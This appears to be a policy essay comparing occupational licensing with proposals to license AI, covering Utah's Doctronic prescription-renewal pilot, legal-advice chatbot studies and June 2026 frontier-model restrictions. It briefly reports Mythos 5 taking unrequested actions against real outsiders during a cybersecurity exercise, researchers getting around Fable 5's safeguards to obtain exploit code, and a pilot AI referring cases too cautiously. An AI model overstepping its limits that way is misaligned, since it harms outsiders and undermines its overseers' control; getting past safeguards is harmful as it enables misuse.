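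Shared flaws are easier to find, though. If a flaw harms one person in 100,000, a doctor who sees 5,000 patients a year would cause such an injury about once in 20 years, and nobody would notice a pattern. A model with 10 million users would cause about 100 injuries, and one correction could prevent more. But someone has to collect and compare reports from all the customers to see the pattern, so a duty to report incidents is more valuable for AI than for doctors.

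### What carries over

Findings about who writes the rules depend less on whether the applicant is a worker or an AI, because legislators, regulators and lobbyists are people in either case. A few AI companies can also organize more easily than thousands of barbers, and each has more to gain from a favorable rule. But they also face stronger opposition, because their customers include large companies that can afford their own lobbyists.

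| Finding about workers | Does it carry over to AI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing cuts employment by about a quarter | Only the direction | There would be fewer sellers, but each could serve any number of customers |
| Stricter rules raise prices | Probably | Less competition raises the markup, even though there is no shortage of labor |
| Workers bear most of the loss | Probably not | Most of the cost would fall on buyers and on companies that never enter |
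| Incumbents gain from grandfathering | Yes, perhaps more strongly | The exemption becomes more valuable as the market grows |
| Longer training adds little quality | Not directly | Software needs no schooling, but paperwork could be just as useless |
| Basic, relevant requirements can prevent serious harm | Probably | One good test covers every copy, if the model behaves the same way in use |
| Researchers struggle to measure rare harm | Partly | Testers can run a model hundreds of thousands of times, but mostly in simulation |
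| Professions shape their own rules | Yes | A few companies have a lot at stake and much of the expertise |
| Boards hesitate to suspend license holders | Yes, for a different reason | The regulator may have no sympathy for the company but fear cutting off its users |
| A bad practitioner harms only his or her own clients | No | Every copy has the same flaw |

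## AI systems doing the work of doctors and lawyers

Every American state licenses doctors and lawyers, and AI systems now do some of their work. Utah has let a company's software renew prescriptions under conditions that resemble a license. Chatbots give legal advice to anyone who asks, mostly without any state's permission.

### A medical license for software

Bressman and colleagues proposed licensing medical AI because they think the existing approval process suits narrow tools better than generative models. The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for tasks such as reading one type of scan. A generative model can interpret lab results, suggest doses and counsel patients. Different companies may have trained it, adapted it and supplied extra software, so it is hard to say who should answer for its mistakes.

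In the version of AI licensing that Penn LDI summarizes, an AI system would first take a national board exam for each thing it was meant to do. It would then work under supervision at an accredited "implementation center", much as a new doctor does a residency. If it did well, the regulator would define its scope of practice: which tasks it could do, for which patients and with how much supervision. Each hospital could set narrower limits and switch the system off if its results were poor.

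The system would take updated tests every year and report on its clinical performance. A digital licensing board would receive complaints and publish a database of disciplined models. It could put a system on probation, demand a correction, or suspend or revoke the license. The FDA could still assess products before they reached the market, so that developers would not have to apply to 50 states. State medical boards could handle much of the discipline.

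State medical boards are an odd choice to regulate AI systems that do doctors' work. Some have been slow to suspend doctors, partly out of sympathy for fellow doctors, but quick to act against unlicensed competitors. An AI system is more like a competitor than a colleague, so a board of doctors might well be stricter with software than with doctors.

Liability would depend on how independently the AI worked. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable when the AI did high-risk tasks or had a restricted license, and the developer would be liable for lower-risk tasks that the AI did more independently. This arrangement is fair if the clinician has time to check the AI's work. But a clinician who approves hundreds of recommendations a day would have to pay for flaws that only the developer could realistically find and fix, and the developer would have less reason to prevent the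 most serious mistakes.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a similar proposal in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman explained how it would apply to a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median human on all three parts of the national medical licensing exam. It would then treat a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians reviewed the cases. Its license would last one or two years and might let it take histories and recommend next steps but not prescribe alone.

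Human doctors only have to pass that exam, not score above the median, so this proposal asks more of AI than of people. The stricter requirement may still exclude few systems. Bressman (2026) argues in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that a board-style exam is no longer meaningful, because a model can do very well on it and still invent facts or tell patients what they want to hear.

Most of the useful evidence would therefore come from the supervised period, which is also the most expensive. To be fairly sure that an AI seriously mishandles fewer than one case in 1,000, a regulator would need about 3,000 reviewed cases without a serious mistake. At five minutes per case, a doctor would spend 250 hours reviewing them. That is a small cost for a product that thousands of clinics will use, but a clinic without doctors can't do the reviews. A single test at a large hospital would avoid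 this problem, but Bergman warns that good results elsewhere don't guarantee good results with a clinic's own patients. A reasonable compromise would be a long test at a large hospital, followed by a short one at each clinic with remote reviewers.

### Bills to license medical AI

Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Many follow a template from the Cicero Institute, according to the Associated Press report *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026). The institute is a nonprofit that favors AI, and its founder also co-founded the software company Palantir.

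The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* would decide which AI systems need a license based on how independently they act and how serious the patient's condition is. An AI that only gives information would not need a license. One that makes suggestions would need a license only for critical, urgent conditions, and one that diagnoses, treats or prescribes by itself would always need one.

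New licensees would spend two years on a provisional license under strict supervision. They would have to carry malpractice insurance, report on their performance every year and monitor it for changes. The medical board would have to decide on each application within 90 days. It could use only the least burdensome rule that dealt with a specific, documented risk.

These limits on the board are a sensible response to the history of occupational licensing, in which boards have kept raising requirements without new evidence of harm. But they could be too tight. Nobody can document a rare injury until it has happened several times, and an understaffed board with a 90-day deadline may approve applications it hasn't properly read. The institute also presents the bill as a remedy for consumer apps without oversight, yet the bill exempts many of them. A chatbot that suggested a new dose to someone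 with diabetes would apparently need no license if a person made the final decision.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would amend the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 to let AI systems prescribe drugs without a human's approval in states that consent. As of April 2026, it was still in committee.

### Utah's prescription pilot

The closest thing to a trial of these ideas began in Utah in January 2026. The company Doctronic runs a website where residents can renew a prescription by talking to a chatbot. The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription, and asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs the patient takes. If it finds no problem, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it refers the patient to a doctor.

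*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) describes a pilot in which an AI renews prescriptions, starting with 192 drugs for chronic conditions. The AI may not start a new treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, argues that the pilot responds to a real problem, because many patients struggle to get or pay for an appointment and doctors who renew prescriptions by email are usually not paid for it.

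Doctronic does not have a license. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division agrees not to enforce certain rules on unlicensed practice and unprofessional conduct as long as the company follows its safety plan. The agreement runs for 12 months from its signing in October 2025, and the state may extend it once by up to 12 more. The company must send monthly reports and tell users how to complain to the state. Either side may end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

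Like Bressman and colleagues' proposal, the pilot has a scope of practice (the list of drugs), a time limit and a supervised period. In the first of three phases, a doctor must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor checks each one soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check only a random sample, which the company's co-founder put at 10 percent in an interview with Fortune (2026).

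The program has no equivalent of a licensing exam. Before the launch, Doctronic relied on its own study of 500 urgent-care video visits, in which its treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2 percent of the time. Presumably few of those visits tested whether a patient should stay on a drug for another three months. Bressman told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on prescription renewals before the launch rather than after it.

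### What the first results show

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot. The AI recommended a renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the doctor wanted more information, such as a lab result, and a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor approved 97 percent of the renewals the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

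| Outcome | Out of every 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information, and the second approved | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor approved | 2 |
| AI referred the case and the doctor agreed with the referral | 19 |
| AI referred the case and the doctor considered this too cautious | 9 |

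In the doctors' opinion, therefore, the AI was too careful more often than it was too lax, which is the better kind of mistake for a new system. The state's AI office said it was in no hurry to reduce the excess caution, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. But Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals.

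The 97 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds because a second doctor reviewed only the cases the first had questioned, which could raise the approval rate but not lower it. Suppose a second doctor had reviewed every recommended renewal and, like the first, questioned 9 percent. Then only 85 percent of renewals would have had both doctors' approval. The doctors would have disagreed with each other in 12 percent of cases, slightly more often than the first doctor disagreed with the AI. This fits the statement in *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's presentation to the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

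Agreement with a doctor is a weak measure of safety here. The sample was small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic. They also based their decisions on information the AI had collected, so they could easily miss a problem it hadn't asked about. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, adds that people tend to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. A fairer test would have independent doctors interview the same patients without seeing what the AI had recommended.

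The AI sees which drugs a pharmacy has dispensed but usually not the patient's medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what the record could add, including kidney tests, blood pressure, a new diagnosis or a recent pregnancy, and acknowledges that such details matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats. It still recommends that Doctronic offer to retrieve the record, or offer a free video visit, and let patients decline both. A strict requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

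After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious injuries from Doctronic's AI prescription renewals, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, but such injuries would probably not show up that soon. To be fairly confident that fewer than one renewal in 10,000 causes serious harm, the state would need about 30,000 renewals without such a case, and someone would have to trace any injury back to the renewal. The page also reports no robust evidence of benefits, because the state planned to measure most of them later.

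The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, and the state had begun an independent review. In October 2026, *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) still cited the figures from May. By then the state had approved other companies, and some were moving on to initial prescriptions for acne. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had also joined the experiment, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). The AI office had asked the medical board to help it evaluate about 40 more proposals.

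Utah is therefore expanding AI prescribing faster than it is publishing evidence about it. Mello warned of this kind of "scope creep", in which a company changes or extends an accepted product without facing the same scrutiny again. A real license would reduce the problem if each new task required its own test.

### The medical board's objection

In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that every renewal requires a clinician to reassess the patient, and that patients who renew without a reassessment may stay on the wrong treatment for years. It also complained that it learned of the pilot only after the launch. The state refused the next day. *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) said that doctors were still approving every renewal, that other medical experts had vetted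 the plan, and that the board's role was only advisory.

Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute told the Associated Press that resistance to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' economic fears, and there is some evidence that this was true of the board. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, all of them doctors or physician assistants. Neither of the two members who represent the public signed. The letter describes renewals as a task "reserved" for licensed practitioners. The signers also demanded a suspension while a doctor was still checking every decision, which was when patients were safest.

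The board also described renewals more strictly than many clinicians handle them. In some clinics, a doctor who has never met the patient works through a queue of requests with little review. Utah pharmacists may dispense a one-time emergency refill, typically for 30 days, without asking the prescriber. In its letter, the board didn't ask the state to stop either practice. Emergency refills are an imperfect comparison, though, because the pharmacist often knows the patient, and a single 30-day supply is less risky than repeated renewals.

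The safety explanation has better evidence here than it did when North Carolina's dentists objected to teeth whitening. Members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about specific drugs. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the medical board, warned that blood thinners become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. After consulting its own experts, the state proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It also proposed that the AI ask about signs of bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent clots, and that patients see a doctor after about 90 days. The experts would have had no reason to recommend these changes if the concerns had been only a pretext.

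Doctors also have little money at stake in renewals, since they often do them unpaid. Utah's primary care doctors are not short of patients either. The number of these doctors per 10,000 residents fell by 14 percent between 2020 and 2024, according to preliminary figures from OPLR, the state's office for reviewing professional licensing. But AI may go on to do more than renewals. Doctronic's co-founder imagines it ordering tests and analyzing the results, so that each doctor could manage thousands more patients.

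Support from outside the profession also counts in the board's favor. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026), which has no fees to protect, endorsed the call for a suspension. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a unanimous vote in May to ratify the letter. Both public members were present and explained later in the meeting why they had not signed it.

Safety concerns therefore explain the detailed objections well, but self-interest, or at least a wish to keep control over who practices medicine, better explains the demand to stop a pilot in which doctors were still making every decision. The AI office also has a stake in the outcome, because Utah created it to run pilots like this one and it looks better if they succeed.

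The dispute might have ended worse if the board had held a veto. Because the board could only advise, the state was able to keep the pilot going while it acted on the useful objections. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. This is some evidence for letting professionals criticize an AI license without letting them decide who gets one.

The state's review after these objections also found a problem with liability. Doctronic had told reporters that it carried malpractice insurance for its AI, but its terms of service said it could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state proposed to delete the malpractice clause and to lift the cap for prescription renewals. Regulators that want patients to be able to sue should review the terms of service before a system launches.

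### Chatbots that give legal advice

Most states let anyone explain the law in general terms but allow only lawyers to apply it to a person's situation. Escher and colleagues tested how often chatbots apply the law in this way. They took 65 court cases about unauthorized practice in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law. For each case, they wrote a first-person account of the client's problem and three requests for the kind of help that the court had reserved for lawyers, such as drafting a document.

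They sent these requests to 23 models, three times each, with and without the user's location. Of the 26,910 responses, 58.4 percent contained advice reserved for lawyers. The rate ranged from 20.3 percent for one of Meta's Llama models to 88.5 percent for DeepSeek R1. Newer models gave such advice more often.

Company policy seems to strongly affect how often AI models give legal advice. Anthropic used to instruct its models, in its published principles, to avoid giving the impression of specific legal advice, but it dropped this instruction in January 2026. Claude Fable 5, which came out later that year, gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. The two models also differ in other ways, so the new policy may not explain the whole gap.

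Escher and colleagues designed every request to elicit legal advice, so the 58.4 percent does not estimate how often chatbots give it in everyday use. The figure is also imprecise because another AI model classified the responses, and it agreed with two human experts less well than they agreed with each other. About 81 percent of the responses suggested seeing a lawyer or a legal aid group. Newer models seemed to do this less, but that trend could be due to chance.

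More importantly, the test measures whether a chatbot obeys the rule, not whether its users are better off, so a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score. To judge quality, Escher and colleagues asked four attorneys to review ten conversations each. The attorneys' main complaint was that chatbots answered without asking for essential facts. For example, the chatbots didn't ask car accident victims about neurological injuries, though clients often mention only their broken bones.

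Chatbots also tended to accept the user's view of the problem. When homeowners asked how to stop a foreclosure sale, several chatbots suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy. One attorney said a lawyer would first ask about the client's finances, since selling the house privately might bring in more money. In immigration cases, chatbots left out some required forms, and one asked about past arrests and visa violations, details that would be confidential if the client told a lawyer but have no such protection when given to a chatbot.

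These criticisms are specific and plausible, and they match the weakness in the Utah data, where the reviewing doctors mostly wanted more information. But the panel had only four attorneys, who knew they were judging chatbots, which compete with their profession. They did not also review advice from ordinary lawyers. The study also did not compare people who used a chatbot with people who had no help, and Escher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which group does better.

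Escher and colleagues cite research that found the number of people filing federal civil cases without a lawyer has risen by more than 50 percent over earlier averages since ChatGPT appeared. They also cite evidence that litigants who draft documents with AI get worse results, but this doesn't show that AI harmed them. If AI makes it easy to file a case, more people will file weak ones, and the average result will get worse even if the documents improve.

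An increase in weak cases can harm opposing parties. In *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, an insurer alleges that ChatGPT practiced law without a license when it advised a claimant and drafted dozens of court filings. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool". Courts have usually focused on what was done rather than who or what did it, which favors the insurer. Rhode and Ricca found that in many places most complaints about unauthorized practice come from lawyers, but this one comes from an opponent who had to respond to the filings.

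In 1999, a federal court found that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for writing wills and other documents, amounted to practicing law. The Texas legislature then adopted a milder rule, changing the state's definition of legal practice to exclude software that carries a disclaimer.

### Three possible rules

A state could allow only humans to practice medicine and law, license AI systems to practice, or let unlicensed AI systems practice if they disclose that they are AI. The best rule depends largely on how each option affects people who have no doctor or lawyer to turn to.

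Suppose 1,000 people have a medical or legal problem and 220 of them can't get a professional, roughly the share of Utah adults without a primary care provider. Bad outcomes happen to 1 percent of people with a professional and 10 percent of people with no help. They happen to 2 percent of people who use a licensed AI, but its price and narrow scope limit it to half of the 220. An unlicensed AI reaches all 220, and bad outcomes happen to either 3 percent or 12 percent of the people who use it. These rates are invented, since no study has measured the real ones.

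| Rule | Bad outcomes if the unlicensed AI's rate is 3% | Bad outcomes if it is 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Only humans practice, and everyone obeys | 30 | 30 |
| AI needs a license, and everyone obeys | 21 | 21 |
| AI needs a license, but people it doesn't reach use unlicensed AI | 13 | 23 |
| AI may practice with disclosure | 14 | 34 |

Disclosure works better than a strictly enforced license if the unlicensed AI is much better than no help, but it is the worst rule in the table if the AI is worse than no help. The calculation also assumes that people who have a professional keep using one. If all 1,000 people switched to an AI with a 3 percent rate of bad outcomes, 30 would have bad outcomes and the gains would disappear. A state therefore needs to know who uses the AI as well as how good it is.

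The evidence on licensing gives little support to a rule that only humans may practice medicine or law. Such a rule would keep prices high, and people who now go without a doctor or lawyer would still go without. For comparison, nurse practitioners did somewhat worse on average than doctors in emergency departments, but in some studies, letting them work independently improved care by making it easier to get. The rule would also be hard to enforce fully, because anyone can download open-weight models, which made up 17 of the 23 that Escher and colleagues tested. A court order against a large company would still have an effect, since the company can change the behavior of all its chatbots at once.

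Licensing AI would probably work better for prescriptions than for legal advice. Pharmacists won't dispense a prescription drug without a valid prescription, so a license is valuable to a company and an unlicensed chatbot can't easily compete. In law, people may represent themselves and use any chatbot to draft their papers, which helps explain why Utah's legal sandbox never attracted an AI that worked by itself. A legal license would be more attractive if it allowed something ordinary chatbots can't do, such as filing documents on a client's behalf.

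The content of the test would matter as much as the decision to license. Midwifery laws saved lives by requiring a few basic, relevant skills, while longer general training for other professions brought little visible benefit. An equivalent test for AI would check whether it asks about bleeding before renewing a blood thinner, asks about immigration history before recommending a form, and hands over cases it can't manage. Exams designed for human graduates test little of this. If the profession sets the standard, it will probably set it too high, and the high fixed cost of meeting it would leave only a few companies in the market.

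Disclosure would give people without help the fastest and cheapest access. Like certification, it leaves buyers free to choose, but a disclaimer doesn't show whether the AI has met any standard. Customers on the home-services website hardly noticed whether a professional had a verified license, so there is little reason to expect users to read a warning carefully. Even a careful reader can't tell which question the chatbot failed to ask. Warning the user also doesn't help an insurer that has to answer dozens of filings. A state that chooses disclosure should therefore keep developers liable for harm and not let a disclaimer waive that liability, as Doctronic's terms of service might have.

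A state can set different rules for different tasks. Disclosure with liability is enough when an AI explains a lease or a lab result, because the user can still ask someone else before acting. A license makes more sense when the AI takes a step that is hard to undo, such as authorizing a drug or submitting an immigration application. Utah could measure how much access improves health by offering the service to a random half of volunteers who have no regular doctor, then comparing both groups' blood pressure and hospital visits a year later.

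## Licensing frontier models and their developers

A regulator can test a system that renews prescriptions on that one job, but a frontier model does thousands of jobs, and even its developer may not know all of them. People who want to license frontier models mostly worry about disasters rather than bad service, and most of the victims of a disaster would be people who neither bought nor sold the model. For example, someone might use a model to design a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers, or the model might escape its developer's control.

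### Licenses to train and licenses to release

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety. They argue for regulating these models because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and the abilities soon spread to other people's models. Their plan starts with safety standards and a duty to register and report. A government could enforce the standards by penalizing violations or by licensing the deployment, and "potentially the development", of frontier models.

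A license to deploy doesn't help if someone steals a model before its release, or if the developer uses a dangerous model internally. A license to develop covers both cases, but the regulator has to decide whether to grant it before there is a model to test.

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework for an AI licensing law, which Congress has not enacted. An independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would have to test models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. The framework would also let people sue over harm from AI, so it combines liability with a safety standard, an approach that Shavell's model supports.

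*Certified Safe* proposes the most detailed design, which would cover any model whose planned training exceeds a large computation threshold. Before training, the company would need an authorization that sets out a timeline, a forecast of the model's abilities and the security measures. During training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the company would plan an experiment to test each one. If the finished model met every requirement, the regulator would issue a "deployment card" stating how the company may use the model and what the company must keep monitoring.

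Licensing frontier models copies how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies types of aircraft. *Certified Safe* (2024) counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That count predates a collision near Washington that killed 67 people in January 2025, and it leaves out the 346 people who died abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified after leaving much of the work to Boeing. Flying is still remarkably safe, but aircraft regulators, unlike regulators of frontier models, can learn from decades of crashes and know what a plane is supposed to do.

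### The argument from external harm

An AI disaster could harm people who never chose the product, and the damages could exceed what the developer could pay. Neither certification nor liability works well under those conditions, so in theory the case for licensing is stronger for frontier AI than for almost any occupation.

The benefit could also justify a high cost. Suppose licensing costs society $10 billion a year, and the disaster it is meant to prevent would do $1 trillion in damage. Licensing pays for itself if it reduces the annual probability of the disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would do $10 trillion in damage, a tenth of a percentage point is enough. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible will still find the license wasteful, and studies of occupational licensing can't settle that disagreement.

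Midwife licensing is the closest historical parallel, but health officials at the time already knew that clean hands prevented infection. Frontier AI has no equally simple precaution that a regulator could require and expect to work.

### Undefined products and unknown risks

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a regulator could define what it was approving. A drug is a particular molecule, and patients take the same one the company tested. A frontier model changes when its developer updates it, a customer trains it further or someone connects it to new tools. Companies will need new approvals constantly unless each approval also covers later versions, including some that nobody has tested.

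They also argue that approval works poorly when nobody can list the possible harms, let alone estimate how likely they are. A drug trial, by contrast, has a defined group of patients and outcomes to measure. *Certified Safe* acknowledges much of this problem. The five main challenges it identifies include writing a complete list of requirements, designing reliable experiments for them and finding a better threshold than computation alone.

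*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha et al., 2024) examines whether governments could feasibly run disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing systems for AI. It argues that many proposals don't match the harm they are meant to prevent, and that conflicts between goals emerge once someone writes a concrete rule. Licensing is especially vulnerable to this criticism because a licensing office has to tell safe models from dangerous ones, while a registry can be useful even if its staff know little about AI.

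Other critics questioned the motives of companies that asked for licenses. When Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, OpenAI was the best-known AI company, and the proposal looked like a way to keep it ahead. Altman told the senators that the rules should not slow small startups or open-source projects, and that the agency should be able to take licenses away.

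Licensing would not automatically have raised OpenAI's profits, because OpenAI would have needed a license too, as in the earlier example of fixed costs. But OpenAI already had safety researchers and lawyers, so it could probably have complied more cheaply than newcomers. The charge is plausible, but we can't tell from the testimony alone whether Altman wanted safety, protection from rivals or both.

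### June 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The White House responded with an executive order on June 2, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

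On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the government's letter gave no specific details of the government's concern.

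The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every other model the company tried, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

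If Anthropic's tests are right, the government took a product away from a very large number of people for almost three weeks because of an ability that was available elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Officials may have had evidence, but they published none, so outsiders can't judge whether the suspension made anyone safer.

Next, on June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the launch was limited to around 20 partners and that the government approved each customer. In its announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were participating. By July 8, the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

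The published account of the Anthropic review is almost entirely about people misusing the model. In July, during the British cybersecurity exercise, Mythos 5 took actions against real outsiders that nobody had asked it to take. The incident illustrates Carpenter and Ezell's point about unknown risks, because the next serious problem differed in kind from the one officials had just spent weeks on. It doesn't show that the review had failed, since the exercise ran without the usual safeguards.

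### Whether this is a license

The order explicitly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one, because the government now influences the standards, the early customers and the release date. The legal publication Lawfare carried a similar analysis, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Adam Conner, a vice president of the center, wrote both, so they represent one person's opinion.

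Some on the right have reached the same conclusion. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute used the phrase "de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same argument about the order itself. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June ban the worst version of a licensing regime, because the ban came after release and followed no agreed test.

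The disclaimer and the ban don't formally contradict each other, because the disclaimer limits only what one section of the order authorizes, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers. The Commerce Department relied on export law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of export controls of its kind, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog describes the law as a strained fit.

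In effect, Anthropic needed a license for most of June, at least to serve foreigners. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of working with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". OpenAI's case is less clear. No published rule prohibited it from releasing GPT-5.6 more widely, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A credible threat can have the same effect as a licensing requirement without giving the company a written standard, a deadline or a decision it can appeal.

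Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that courts would quickly block a real permit system that had no basis in statute. If courts treat a model's output as speech, even a licensing law would need clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review. Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions that meet those requirements. Anthropic also supports a legal power to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is transparent and based on technical facts.

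### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

State legislatures have mostly required disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It also requires large developers to register with the state. Both laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

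Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in January 2027. It is the first law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The revenue threshold protects small companies from paperwork, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could train a frontier model and stay below the threshold. A threshold based on a model's abilities would match the risk better, but it would be much harder to apply because testing a model is more difficult than adding up a company's revenue.

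None of the three laws requires developers to get a state's permission before releasing a model, but New York will have a list of developers and Illinois will have auditors who judge them. A legislature could create something close to a license by adding one sentence that prohibits releasing a model without a favorable audit. Registration laws for occupations made licensing more likely before 1940, but their effect since 1980 is too small or uncertain to detect, so it would be a guess to say that the AI laws will become licenses.

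Congress may also intervene. The law firm Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft that would create a federal framework and temporarily override some state AI laws. The events of June show a faster route to licensing than any state amendment. The ban on Anthropic's models came just ten days after the order's disclaimer and didn't require a new law.

### Who lobbied and who was left out

The most visible demand for a stricter order came from outside the AI industry, although AI companies that wanted licenses to keep competitors out should have welcomed one. More than 60 allies of President Trump, including Steve Bannon, urged him to test and approve powerful models before release, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). An earlier draft of the order would have given the government up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according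 to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The president reportedly dropped a previous version after calls from technology leaders and his former AI adviser David Sacks, as The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* recounts.

OpenAI's position seems to have changed since 2023. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* said that such a process should not "become the long-term default". In Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI pointed to OpenAI executives' work with Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for rules the industry likes. This apparent change is some evidence against the theory that OpenAI wants a license as a barrier to entry. It isn't conclusive, because a company could dislike unpredictable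 approvals and still want a predictable license that its rivals would struggle to get.

The framework may favor incumbents even if they didn't ask for it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House planned to give the details only to companies in the process. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials previewed it with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Newcomers can't prepare for a review if they haven't seen its details. The law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* adds that trusted partners get new models before their competitors do, under criteria nobody has defined.

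In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than two dozen groups from left and right asked in September for the White House AI framework to be published. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records. The blog Bot Mutiny reported in *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) that on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found, including the seven-page framework. Secrecy makes sense for the test questions, but it is harder to defend for the definition of a covered model or the procedure for an appeal.

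Amazon, whose complaint led to the June ban, also builds its own models. In the North Carolina teeth-whitening case, complaints from competitors suggested an attempt to limit competition. But Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic and sells access to its models, so it had little reason to want Fable 5 off the market.

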